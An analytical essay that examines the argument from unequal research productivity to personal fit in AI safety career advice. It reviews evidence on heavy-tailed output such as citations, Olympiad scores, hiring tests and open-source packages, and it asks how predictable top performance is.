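# Unequal Research Productivity and the Case for Personal Fit in AI Safety Careers

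## The argument from unequal output to personal fit

The argument from personal fit is common in career advice for AI safety, the field of research, policy and organisational work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. The argument is that a few people produce a large part of the valuable output in research and some other complex work, so someone choosing among several important careers should lean towards the one where she is most likely to excel, even if another looks somewhat more important.

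The argument's best-known advocate is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2011. The organization, named after the number of working hours in a typical career, gives free advice to people who want their work to do good, and aims some of it at the "unusually ambitious and high-performing". For years it covered many problems, from global health to pandemics, but in early 2025 it moved most of its effort to AI. In its current strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its focus as "existential-scale issues stemming from the creation of advanced AI".

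Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People's output is very unequal.
2. The output that researchers can measure, such as papers and citations, tracks real value.
3. People can partly predict who will produce a lot, and in which job.
4. So a better fit can outweigh a moderate difference in importance between two paths.

Evidence for one of the first three claims is not evidence for the others. Lottery winnings, for example, are extremely unequal, and their dollar amount is exactly what they are worth, but they depend on luck, so nobody can choose to play the lottery for a living because of a talent for it.

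### Ten invented researchers

A hypothetical example helps define the terms. An institute hires ten researchers, and the director notes whether each has a strong or an ordinary early record. Ten years later, she totals the value of what each has produced, in arbitrary units.

| Researcher | Early record | Predicted output | Realised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | strong | 13 | 40 |
| Boris | ordinary | 7 | 20 |
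| Chen | strong | 13 | 10 |
| Dina | strong | 13 | 8 |
| Emil | ordinary | 7 | 6 |
| Farah | strong | 13 | 5 |
| Goran | ordinary | 7 | 4 |
| Hana | ordinary | 7 | 3 |
| Ivo | strong | 13 | 2 |
| Jun | ordinary | 7 | 2 |

Realised output is what people turn out to have produced. The ten people here produced 100 in total, an average of 10 each, but seven of them produced less than that. A top share is the fraction of all output that comes from the top 10% or the top 1% of people. In this group the top 10% is one person, Amara, who produced 40% of the output.

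A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up a large share of the total, as they do here. If the ten had produced between 6 and 14 units each, with the same total, the top person's share would have been 14%, and losing that person would have reduced the institute's output by little more than losing anyone else. Mathematicians usually treat "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property that depends on how a distribution behaves at arbitrarily large values. Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, advise against this usage in practice, because some technically heavy-tailed distributions look much like a normal bell curve over the range of values people actually encounter. They prefer to ask how heavy the tail is, and to compare the shares of the total that come from the top.

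Predicted output is what we would expect people to produce given what we can know beforehand. Suppose the director has learned from earlier cohorts that people with strong records go on to average 13 units and the rest average 7. Those averages are her predictions, and they are far more even than the results, with nobody's predicted share exceeding 13%. If Y is output and X is the early record, predicted output is E[Y | X], the expected value of Y given X. With no information, she would predict 10 for everyone, and with perfect foresight, she would predict the exact figures in the right-hand column. Daniel and Todd call actual output "ex-post" performance and predicted output "ex-ante" performance. Much of their work distinguishes the two, since a person choosing a career has only predictions to go on.

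Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a job over the long run, divided by the average for others likely to take it. If the ten are typical of the people who would join such an institute, a newcomer who would produce 20 units there has a fit of 2, and one who would produce 5 has a fit of 0.5. If a newcomer knows only that her early record is strong, her best estimate of her fit is 1.3.

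### The 2021 review and its caution

Daniel and Todd published their review on 25 March 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Max Daniel was the lead author and did most of the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, building on Todd's start. They took up the question because the movement would want to aim its recruitment at the people who would achieve most, if it could identify them in advance.

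Daniel and Todd described their work as a "shallow literature review" with some theoretical argument added, and they warned readers to check any specific number before relying on it. They concluded that realised output is heavy-tailed in many fields, though to very different degrees, and that predicted output is heavy-tailed in at least one, science. Their best guess was that the same holds for complex work more widely, wherever results can range over many orders of magnitude, but they called this "debatable rather than conclusively established by the literature". They ended the investigation "a little less confident" than before that very heavy-tailed predictions are widespread, and they thought the common arguments for the view were "often too quick". They still held that it is often reasonable to act as though predicted output were heavy-tailed, at least for expert work as opposed to ordinary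 jobs.

Todd then wrote a ten-point summary for a wider audience, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, published on 7 May 2021. This is the version people usually cite. Todd opens it by saying that the differences can be very important and people often fail to appreciate them, but that the point is "also often oversold". One reason is luck. If chance produced the long tail of past results, the tail doesn't predict anyone's future results, so 80,000 Hours expects predicted output to be less heavy-tailed than a naive reading of past data would suggest.

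The article's advice makes a bolder claim. It suggests that in a field like scientific research, a small gain in relative fit could justify changing paths, because moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make expected output "several times higher". That seems too strong even by the review's own tables, in which a physicist at the 90th percentile of career citations has about one and a half times as many as one at the 80th. The gap is larger in some fields, but the article uses research as its example.

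### Whether measured output is real value

Nobody has a direct measure of how much good a scientist does, so the evidence comes from proxies such as citations, sales and company valuations. According to the 2021 article, a proxy can be heavy-tailed even when what it is meant to measure is not. If everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations, a small difference in quality becomes a huge difference in citations.

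In the forum discussion under the review, one reader pressed this point by asking how much it matters to fund the best scientist. The reader argued that the runner-up's work is probably not much worse, that the best scientist may well build on it, and that if the best person gets 1,000 more citations, it does not follow that a funder should pay 1,000 more to get her. Daniel replied that people who want to improve the world should care about outcomes, whatever combination of talent, resources and luck produced them. The reader answered that this could still mislead a funder if the top scientist gets the citations while all the good ones contribute about equally.

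The reader seems to have the stronger argument. Outcomes are what matter in the end, but a citation count is an outcome only for the person cited. Outcomes are even harder to measure in AI safety, where the goal is to prevent a catastrophe.

Differences in output could also understate differences in value. Daniel and Todd leave open whether a person must reach some threshold of performance to have any impact in a young field without settled questions or methods, and they name parts of AI safety as a possible case. With such a threshold, value would be even more concentrated than output. If researchers at the invented institute who produced fewer than 15 units had no impact, Amara and Boris would account for all of the value.

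### Fit as a multiplier

The step from unequal output to career choice is a piece of arithmetic, and 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* sets it out:

total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

A path's average impact is the mean impact of the careers of people who enter it, and a person's fit scales that average up or down. Someone comparing two paths should therefore take the one she fits better whenever her advantage in fit is proportionally larger than the other path's advantage in average impact.

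In the article's example, a person expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, her fit is 1 in A and 2 in B. She then does equal good in either option if A is twice as impactful on average. If A is only one and a half times as impactful, she does more good in B.

The figure of two is an assumption that depends on how heavy the tail is. For the top 30% of people to produce twice the average, they must produce 60% of all output. In general, the break-even ratio is the top group's share of output divided by its share of people. At the invented institute, the best three produce 70% of the output, so the ratio is 2.3. In the more even group, with outputs from 6 to 14, the best three would produce about 39%, so being among them would offset only a 1.3-fold difference in impact between paths.

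The example also assumes that she knows she will be in the top 30%, and usually she will know much less. Of the five researchers with strong early records, two finished in the top three. A strong early record gave an expected fit of 1.3 rather than 2.3, so it could justify passing over a path up to 1.3 times as impactful. The article's main point still holds, since differences that are "only a little bit predictable" can still matter, but how much they matter depends on how good the prediction is.

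80,000 Hours gives further reasons to weigh fit heavily. Success in almost any field brings connections, credibility and money, so its second formula multiplies career capital, the resources a person can use later, by fit. Its example is Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear power. Excellent people are also harder to replace, which raises their counterfactual impact, the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them. People who are good at their work also tend to enjoy it and stick with it.

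The advice is to identify some high-impact paths first, then choose among them by fit. The reason for this order is the relative size of the two factors. *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' current career guide, argues that some of the careers open to a person may have hundreds of times more impact than others. If that is right, a fit of 2 or 3 cannot make up for choosing a path at the bottom of the range, though it can easily decide between two paths near the top. The article itself speaks of taking a job from one's "second tier for impact" when the fit is better.

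The personal fit article belongs to a series that 80,000 Hours stopped updating in 2023, and it now refers readers to the career guide, which is also a Penguin book, *80,000 Hours* (2026). The guide's chapter on the subject, *How to find the right career for you*, still says that fit matters more than people think because performance differs so much, and it still multiplies fit by average impact. It also acknowledges that luck accounts for some of the differences. But it defines fit more loosely, comparing a person with the average in one place and with "the typical person in the field" in another. In a heavy-tailed field, average output is higher than the typical person's. At the invented institute, the midpoint is 5.5 units and the average is 10, so someone who would produce 10 would be nearly twice as productive as her typical colleague, but her fit in the formula would be only 1.

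### The argument at work in AI safety

Aaron Gertler uses the argument in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an April 2026 career review for 80,000 Hours. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for AI safety and creating the organisations, courses and events that help them work. Gertler writes that talent is "often 'heavy-tailed'", with top performers considerably more productive than their peers, and infers that the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people join. AI companies can offer such people millions of dollars, so fieldbuilders have to win them over with arguments and ideas.

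According to the review, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but typically only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. As a result, there is often "a significant gap between the best- and second-best candidates", and some positions, especially senior ones, are hard to fill at all. The larger this gap, the greater the first choice's counterfactual impact. If an employer expects 13 units from its first choice and 12 from its second, the first choice adds 1 by accepting the job. If the employer expects only 7 from the second, the first choice adds 6.

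The review does not measure the gap, which could exist without heavy-tailed talent. When a handful of qualified people hold most of the offers, an employer may find that its second choice is no longer available and its third is far weaker, even if the qualified people are all about equally good. A shortage of a particular skill would produce the same gap. One of the review's cases suggests such a shortage. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

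Because of that imbalance, the review recommends fieldbuilding even to people who are a strong fit for other AI safety roles, which implies that the first factor in the formula can outweigh the second. For a person with a fit of 2 in research and 1 in fieldbuilding, the advice is right only if the average fieldbuilder achieves more than twice what the average researcher does. The closest the review comes to an estimate is for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with seven staff. Nearly 1,000 of its students now work full time in AI safety. If its courses made each of them just 10% more likely to join the field, the review calculates, that equals almost 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. But the formula uses the output of the average fieldbuilder, and BlueDot is one of the field's successes.

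## How unequal output is, and what makes it so

Output is extremely unequal in some kinds of work and fairly even in others. The table shows the share of output that comes from the top 1% in five of the data sets that Daniel and Todd collected. If everyone produced the same amount, each figure would be 1%. Y Combinator, in the top row, is an American firm that invests in very young startups.

| Output | Group | Top 1% share |
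|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity | Y Combinator companies | over 80% |
| Career citations | Physicists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Career papers | Physicists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Work in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | Job applicants | 3.7% (probably 1.8%) |
| Work in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | Job applicants | 3.0% (probably 1.5%) |

The two figures for ordinary jobs are probably twice as high as they should be. They rest on a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, who treated output in such jobs as following a bell curve. Daniel and Todd give the standard deviation for medium-complexity jobs as 31.8% of the average. In a bell curve, the top 1% lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so they would produce 1 + 2.67 × 0.318, or about 1.8, times the average, which is 1.8% of the total. The same calculation for low-complexity jobs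 gives 1.5%. The review also puts the best cook in 10,000 at only 2.2 times the median, which is inconsistent with the whole top 1% averaging 3.7 times the mean. 80,000 Hours repeats the higher figures in its summary.

The error matters because Daniel and Todd compare the cooks' 3.7% with the physicists' 4.0% to show that a heavy-tailed distribution can be nearly as even as a bell curve. With the corrected figure, the physicists' top share is more than double the cooks'.

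They are still right, more broadly, that knowing only that a field is heavy-tailed doesn't tell someone how unequal it is. Equity, citations and papers all count as heavy-tailed, but the top 1% of physicists write four times as many papers as the average physicist in the sample, while the top 1% of Y Combinator companies hold more than 80 times the average equity.

### Log-normal or power law

Researchers usually describe heavy tails with one of two distributions. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply. In a power law, extreme values thin out more slowly, and each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies output by the same factor.

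The review's figures for career citations come from a log-normal model. A physicist who outranks 90% of the sample has 3.1 times the median number of citations, rising to 7.5 times at 99%, 14 times at 99.9% and 25 times at 99.99%. The factor by which citations grow from one of these levels to the next falls from 2.4 to 1.8. A power law that matched the model at 90% and 99% would instead give 18 times the median at 99.9% and 44 times at 99.99%.

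The curves differ most at the top, where there are the fewest people to compare them with. Of the 2,887 physicists in the sample, about 29 are in the top 1% and three are in the top 0.1%. In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws. They ruled out a power law in seven, and in 16 of the other 17, some rival curve fitted about as well. Even people who agree on a power law can get very different answers. Two standard software packages, run on the same data about bestselling authors, gave exponents of 2.08 and 2.20. With the first, the top 1% have 71% of the weeks on the list, and with the second, they have 46%.

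80,000 Hours thinks log-normals usually fit better, if anything. But a log-normal can be almost perfectly even. Its inequality depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The top 1% hold a share of Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. With σ = 0.1, that share is 1.3%. σ is about 0.57 for the physicists' papers and 0.87 for their citations, and it would have to be about 3.2 for the top 1% to hold 80%. So anyone who argues that research output must be very unequal because many factors multiply to produce it also has to show that those factors vary a lot.

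### Population and unit

Sinatra and colleagues selected the physicists in the table for a 2016 model of scientific careers. Each had to have published for at least 20 years, written at least ten papers and never gone more than five years without one. Among them, the top 10% wrote 24% of the papers.

*Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) used a broad sample of 152,043 scientists at Polish institutions who published between 1992 and 2021, including doctoral students. Kwiek and Roszka divided the three decades into six-year periods and ranked everyone with at least one article within each period and discipline. The top 10% produced between 43.8% and 46.6% of the output, and the top 1% between 10.1% and 11.6%. These shares hardly changed while the number of active scientists quadrupled. The shares varied more between disciplines. In the latest period, the top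 10% produced 39% of the output in mathematics and 58% in pharmacology.

Some of the gap between 24% and roughly half may come from the method. Six years is shorter than a career, so good and bad stretches have less time to even out. Kwiek and Roszka also give more weight to papers in highly cited journals, though they report very similar patterns without the weights. The main reason for the gap is probably the people who publish once or twice and leave, since they add many names to the bottom 90% but few papers.

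Daniel and Todd suspect that output is more unequal in more select groups, but here it is more even in the select group. For career choice, the right comparison depends on the person. A new doctoral student competes with many people who will leave early, so the Polish figures describe her peers better. The physicists are a better comparison for an established researcher.

Measured inequality also depends on the unit. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline* (Petersen, Wang and Stanley, 2009) splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors and divides its citations by the average for that journal and year. If a paper has four authors and twice the average citations, each author gets a quarter of a "paper share" and half a "citation share". From the paper's data on the journal *Nature*, Daniel and Todd calculate that the top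 1% of authors hold 14% of paper shares and 26% of citation shares. Both figures leave out the least productive authors. The paper-share figure covers only people with the equivalent of a solo article in *Nature*, about 8% of the total.

Citations vary even more between individual papers than between researchers. The 1,000-fold gap in science that the 80,000 Hours career guide mentions is between individual papers. A career includes many papers, so high and low citation counts partly balance out. In the review's model, a physicist at the threshold of the top 0.01% has about 25 times as many career citations as the median physicist.

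### Why output is so unequal

One possible cause is that abilities multiply. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of five abilities, such as choosing problems, technical skill, effort, writing and persistence. Someone 20% above average in each produces 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the average. If her output depended on the average of the five abilities, she would produce only 1.2 times the average. The physicist William Shockley speculated in 1957 that productivity might work this way, and listed eight things a scientist needs in order to publish, from thinking of a good problem to profiting from criticism. With eight abilities, the same 20% edge gives about 4.3 times the average.

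This doesn't produce a very long tail by itself. If the five abilities are independent and each has a standard deviation of 20%, a person with 2.5 times the average output is barely in the top 1%, and the top 1% produce about 3% of the total. That share is larger than the corrected figure for cooks and smaller than the physicists' share of papers. The tail would be longer if there were more abilities, if each varied more, or if they tended to go together, as cognitive abilities do.

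Whether abilities multiply is unsettled. In ordinary jobs, the evidence tends to favour adding them. Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson found support for addition in four data sets in 1998, although three earlier papers had favoured multiplication. A 2017 meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues also favoured addition. This fits the thin tails of output in ordinary jobs, but it is weak evidence about research, and Daniel and Todd didn't take a side.

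Output can also depend on a chain of steps that must all succeed. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a ten-step task, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task 90% of the time, compared with only 35% for someone who is 90% reliable at each step. A 10% advantage at each step therefore becomes a 2.6-fold advantage overall.

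But even a perfect worker would complete only about 1.1 times as many tasks as the one who is 99% reliable. Chains can therefore explain why careless people achieve much less than careful ones, but not why a few people achieve 25 times the median, unless the tasks differ greatly in value.

Chains also make a person's output depend on her colleagues. Suppose ten people each handle one step. Replacing a 90% reliable member with a 99% reliable one raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points if the other nine are 99% reliable, but by only 3.5 points if they are 90% reliable. The economist Michael Kremer, who proposed the O-ring model in 1993, concluded that the most able workers would gather in the same few firms.

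Markets can further magnify small differences. A cook can feed only so many people, but an author can sell any number of copies of a book without writing any more. If 90% of buyers pick the better of two textbooks, it sells nine times as many copies as its rival, even if it is only 5% better. Sherwin Rosen described such markets in his 1981 work on the economics of superstars.

Success can also lead to more success, a process called cumulative advantage. For example, one of two equally able scientists might happen to win an early grant. If her output then grows by 10% a year and her colleague's by 5%, she will be producing about 2.5 times as much as her colleague after 20 years. Petersen and colleagues report evidence of this effect in the intervals between an author's successive papers in leading journals, though growing skill could also affect those intervals.

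### Do citations and sales exaggerate ability?

Market effects and early success are further reasons to doubt proxies such as citations and sales. According to the review, the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that such an author is probably not 25 times more talented, and that the author and the marketing team may be only slightly better in a winner-take-most market.

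Daniel agreed, and said the review was never meant to explain such gaps by talent alone. He added that popularity and quality are hard to separate, since book sales depend partly on how good the book is, and even Nobel Prizes probably depend partly on popularity. 80,000 Hours also replies that scientific output would probably be heavy-tailed even without a popularity effect, because research is complex, autonomous work with no ceiling on its value.

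There is direct evidence that popularity affects citation counts. Larivière and Gingras, whose study Kwiek and Roszka describe, found 4,532 pairs of identical papers published in two different journals. The copy in the higher-impact journal got twice as many citations, a difference that can't reflect the quality of the work. A factor of two is well short of the 7.5-fold gap between the median physicist and one at the threshold of the top 1%. But a well-placed paper can also help its author win the next grant or job, so the effect over a career could be larger. Citation gaps are therefore probably wider than gaps in ability, by an unknown amount.

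Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, used 433,546 articles to compare the most productive 10% of Polish scientists with the rest. The two groups were similar in the lower half of the journal ranking but differed at the top. In computer science between 2016 and 2021, the top performers placed on average 46% of their articles in the top tenth of journals, compared with 28% for the others. The gap was smaller in biology, at 34% against 28%. Kwiek and Roszka conclude that top journals act as gates to the scientific elite.

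Part of this result follows from how they define a top performer. They weight each article by its journal's percentile raised to the power of 2.5, so one article at the 95th percentile counts as much as five at the 50th. This makes someone who publishes in top journals much more likely to count as a top performer. They report that the main pattern held when they changed the weights or split credit among co-authors. Even so, it is unclear from the data whether the journals create the advantage or accept the better papers.

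### AI safety researchers

None of the review's data sets covers AI safety researchers, and Daniel and Todd ask for data closer to the decisions they have in mind. The nearest evidence is about related groups, such as programmers, whose output is on Daniel and Todd's list of heavy-tailed quantities. The list also includes donations reported in a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement. The top 1% of respondents gave 57% of the money, but giving is a poor guide to research. In the Polish data, the top 10% of computer scientists produced 45% of their field's output between 2016 and 2021.

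The claim that talent in AI safety is heavy-tailed is therefore an extrapolation from other fields, and the degree of inequality it implies depends greatly on which field is used. If AI safety research resembles long careers in physics, the top 1% of researchers would account for perhaps 4% to 7% of measured output. A few founders could account for most of the total if founding an AI safety organisation resembles founding a startup.

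## How well top performers can be predicted

Results can be heavy-tailed and partly predictable even when the predictions are not heavy-tailed. In a lottery, for example, people's expected winnings are proportional to the number of tickets they buy, so, as Daniel and Todd point out, expected winnings have the same distribution as ticket sales. If everyone buys between one and ten tickets, nobody's expected winnings are more than ten times anyone else's, however large the jackpot.

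The same reasoning applies to work. Suppose output Y is the product of two independent factors: X, which we can measure beforehand, and X′, which we can't. Someone whose X we have measured as x will produce x × X′. Because the factors are independent, x tells us nothing about her X′, so our best estimate of it is the average across everyone, m. Her predicted output is therefore

E[Y | X = x] = x × m

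Since m is the same for everyone, predicted output is X times a constant, and it is exactly as heavy-tailed as X.

For example, suppose ability X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and luck X′ is log-normal with σ = 1. The top 1% of results then make up more than 9% of all output, but the most able 1% of people are expected to produce only 1.5% of it.

Daniel and Todd explain how predicted output in complex work could still be heavy-tailed. If output is the product of 100 factors and we can measure 50 of them, the product of those 50 can also be heavy-tailed. Advantages can also compound. In a lottery where the chance of winning rose with the square of the number of tickets, ten tickets would be worth 100 times as much as one. Ability might work a little like this if good students get into better universities and then find better first jobs.

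80,000 Hours suggests that someone who doesn't know which kind of field she is in should guess that it has a heavy tail, because a mixture of a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. That is strictly true only very far out in the tail. At any fixed point, such as the top 1%, the estimate falls between the heavy-tailed and thin-tailed figures. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the most promising 1% of people will produce ten times the average, and a 70% chance that they will produce twice the average. Their expected output is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 times the average.

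### Predicting physicists' careers

The best evidence that a heavy tail can be partly predictable comes from the 2,887 physicists with long careers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, counted the citations that each of their papers received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any paper in between. But some physicists' papers consistently attracted more citations than others', which wouldn't happen if every paper's citations came from the same random draw. The model that Sinatra and colleagues proposed is

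citations to a paper = Q × p

Here Q is the person factor, a multiplier that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper with the same distribution for everyone.

Luck accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers, since the variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q (0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21)). Over many papers, good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If we average the logarithms of citations over 20 papers per scientist, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93 / 20, or about 0.05, and Q accounts for 82% of the differences between scientists.

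Total citations also depend on how many papers someone writes, which seems to matter at least as much as Q. Both multiply the total, and the number of papers varies more, with a log-variance of 0.33. Daniel and Todd, however, attribute the differences in career citations primarily to Q.

Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers and used it to predict her h-index after 40 papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which she has h papers with at least h citations each. Among scientists with at least 100 papers, the prediction was within two standard deviations of the actual h-index for 71%. That rose to 81% when they used the first 50 papers to predict the h-index after 70. This is much better than chance, but the figure should be about 95% if the model's margins of error were right. The first task was also easier because half of the 40 papers already existed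 when the prediction began. Daniel and Todd report that when the first 20 papers were used to predict the h-index after 70, about 40% of predictions missed by more than two standard deviations.

Such predictions come too late for most career choices. Because the method uses ten years of citations, Q can't be estimated from someone's first six years of papers until 16 years after they start publishing. Everyone in the sample had published for at least 20 years, so the results don't show how well early papers would predict the careers of people who might leave research.

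Q seems stable. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers, and in 95% of them Q changed no more than chance would explain. But they don't know what determines it. It could reflect a scientist's education, institution or subfield, since the equations don't depend on the source of Q.

### Whether Q is talent

Sinatra and colleagues also found that Q identified Nobel Prize winners better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) estimated from their graphs that the sample had 25 Nobel winners and about 2,890 other scientists. But only five of the winners were among the 25 scientists with the highest Q, and the correlation between being in that top 25 and winning the prize was 0.19. Simkin concluded that any ability behind a high Q is more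 likely to be a talent for marketing than for producing better work.

The correlation understates how useful Q is. Nobel winners were 0.9% of the sample but 20% of the top 25 scientists by Q, so a scientist in that group was 23 times as likely as average to have won. Q is useful for drawing up a shortlist of physicists, though it does poorly at picking the winners from that list. Many excellent physicists also never win a Nobel Prize because so few are awarded.

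Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) poses a more serious challenge. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations were random. After that, most new citations were copied from old ones, and a citation was more likely to be copied if the cited paper's author already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers after 20 rounds, which represented ten years. The chance of that would be 0.2% if citations were purely random. The overall pattern of citations also looked much like the physicists'.

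A scientist's papers can do consistently well because of early luck and the reputation it brings. In Simkin's simulation, early citations would help predict later ones, but nobody could have predicted the most-cited scientists before the first citations came in, and their work was no better than anyone else's. Simkin doesn't claim that real citations are this arbitrary, and he notes that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians.

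Luck also plays a large part outside physics. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) fitted the same model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. In all of them, luck varied more than the person factor and accounted for 51% to 56% of the variation in the success of single works, including 52% in theoretical computer science. The share for physicists was much higher, at 82%, perhaps because they had all lasted 20 years in one field and so were more alike.

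### Open-source software

In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried to separate a stable personal factor from momentum, the temporary boost that one success gives the next. They studied programmers who publish packages, which are software that other programmers can build on, and measured each package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years.

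Two projects by the same person tend to have similar impact. If a lasting trait causes this, projects far apart in a career should be as similar as neighbouring ones, whereas momentum would make the similarity fade as projects get further apart. In the main analysis of about 14,000 careers, the lasting trait explained about a fifth of the similarity and momentum explained the rest.

Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that fraction at 18%, 35% or 100%, depending on which half of the programmers they used and how they handled a gap in the data between 2020 and 2022. They are more confident that a stable factor exists than about its size, and they warn that the factor includes visibility and position as well as skill.

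Next, they asked whether the stable factor had become more or less important since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared the same people's projects before and after the release, and subtracted the change in an earlier group to account for ageing. The stable factor's share of the variation in impact rose by 0.03 more than ageing would explain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23. Since the share was only about 0.3 beforehand, a large change in either direction is still possible. The comparison leaves out projects begun after September 2023, because each project needed two years to gather users before the data ended in September 2025. It therefore covers the period of the first chatbots and code-completion tools, but not that of today's coding agents.

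### Olympiads and hiring tests

People at the start of their careers have no citations or software to judge them by, but they may have test scores. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Those with higher scores published more and were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

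In an earlier version of the paper, which Daniel and Todd cite, each extra point is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Citation copying can't easily explain this, because the score comes before the first paper, though a medal may itself lead to opportunities.

Daniel and Todd treat the result as evidence of a heavy-tailed prediction, but the maximum score of 42 points limits how long the tail can be. Even a perfect score predicts only about six times as many citations as a score of zero.

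Circumstances matter too. Agarwal and Gaule found that participants from low-income countries later received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. That gap is larger than the one associated with a ten-point difference in score.

When an outcome is rare, most of the people picked out by even a very good predictor don't achieve it. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched competitors in five science Olympiads with the winners of 126 scientific awards. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 alumni of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. Of the prize winners, 95% had never competed in any of the five Olympiads, partly because the competitions used to be much smaller. The other Olympiads were less predictive than mathematics, with only one prize winner found from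 chemistry and none from biology.

For ordinary jobs, the evidence comes from tests that employers use. In 2021, Daniel and Todd cited a correlation of 0.65 between general mental ability and job performance, from a 2016 analysis by Schmidt and colleagues. They noted that the figure was disputed, and that two older analyses of broadly the same data gave 0.51 and 0.22. The current 80,000 Hours career guide gives a correlation of 0.31, citing a 2022 meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

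Much of the disagreement is about a statistical correction. Employers can measure job performance only for the people they hire, who tend to have similar, fairly high test scores. This makes a test look less predictive than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that the 2016 analysis had adjusted it too far.

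Lowering the correlation from 0.65 to 0.31 reduces the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for from 42% (0.65²) to about 10%. The best method in the newer table is an interview that asks every candidate the same planned questions. It has a correlation of 0.42 and accounts for 18% of the variation. The correlation is 0.33 for samples of the actual work, 0.19 for unplanned interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

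These figures cover only the first couple of years in a job, and 80,000 Hours expects longer-term predictions to be worse. But people who apply for a job have usually judged themselves a reasonable fit, which lowers the correlations. The same tests might be more predictive for someone who hasn't yet chosen a field.

### From the 80th percentile to the 95th

These results let us test 80,000 Hours' claim that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in research could make someone's expected output "several times higher".

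In a log-normal distribution, moving up from one percentile to another multiplies output by e^(σd), where d is the distance between the two percentiles on a standard bell curve. That distance is 0.44 from the 80th to the 90th percentile and 0.80 from the 80th to the 95th. For the physicists' career citations, σ is 0.87, so these moves multiply citations by 1.5 and 2, respectively.

Those gains are in realised output. They would be smaller for a physicist who knew her Q exactly but nothing else about her future. The σ for Q is 0.46, so for a given number of papers the gains would be about 1.2 and 1.4. Physicists with a high Q also tend to write more papers, which raises the gains to about 1.3 and 1.7. If she could also predict her number of papers perfectly, the gains would again be close to 1.5 and 2.

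A power law allows larger gains. If the tail has exponent a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail, a researcher who is k times as rare produces k^(1/a) times as much. The top 5% is four times as rare as the top 20%, so moving from the 80th percentile to the 95th multiplies output by 4^(1/a), which is at least 3 only if a is about 1.26 or less. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th multiplies output by 2^(1/a), which is less than 2 if the distribution has a finite average.

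| Output | 80th to 90th | 80th to 95th |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' citations, predicted from Q, same number of papers | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Physicists' citations, predicted from Q, allowing for more papers | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Physicists' career citations, realised | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Citation shares in *Nature*, realised (a ≈ 1.4) | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Weeks on the bestseller list, realised (a ≈ 1.2) | 1.8 | 3.2 |

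The claim is therefore too strong for research. It nearly holds if we compare the average physicist in the top 5% with one exactly at the 80th percentile, since the first has about three times as many citations. But that compares a whole group, including its biggest stars, with a single point in the distribution.

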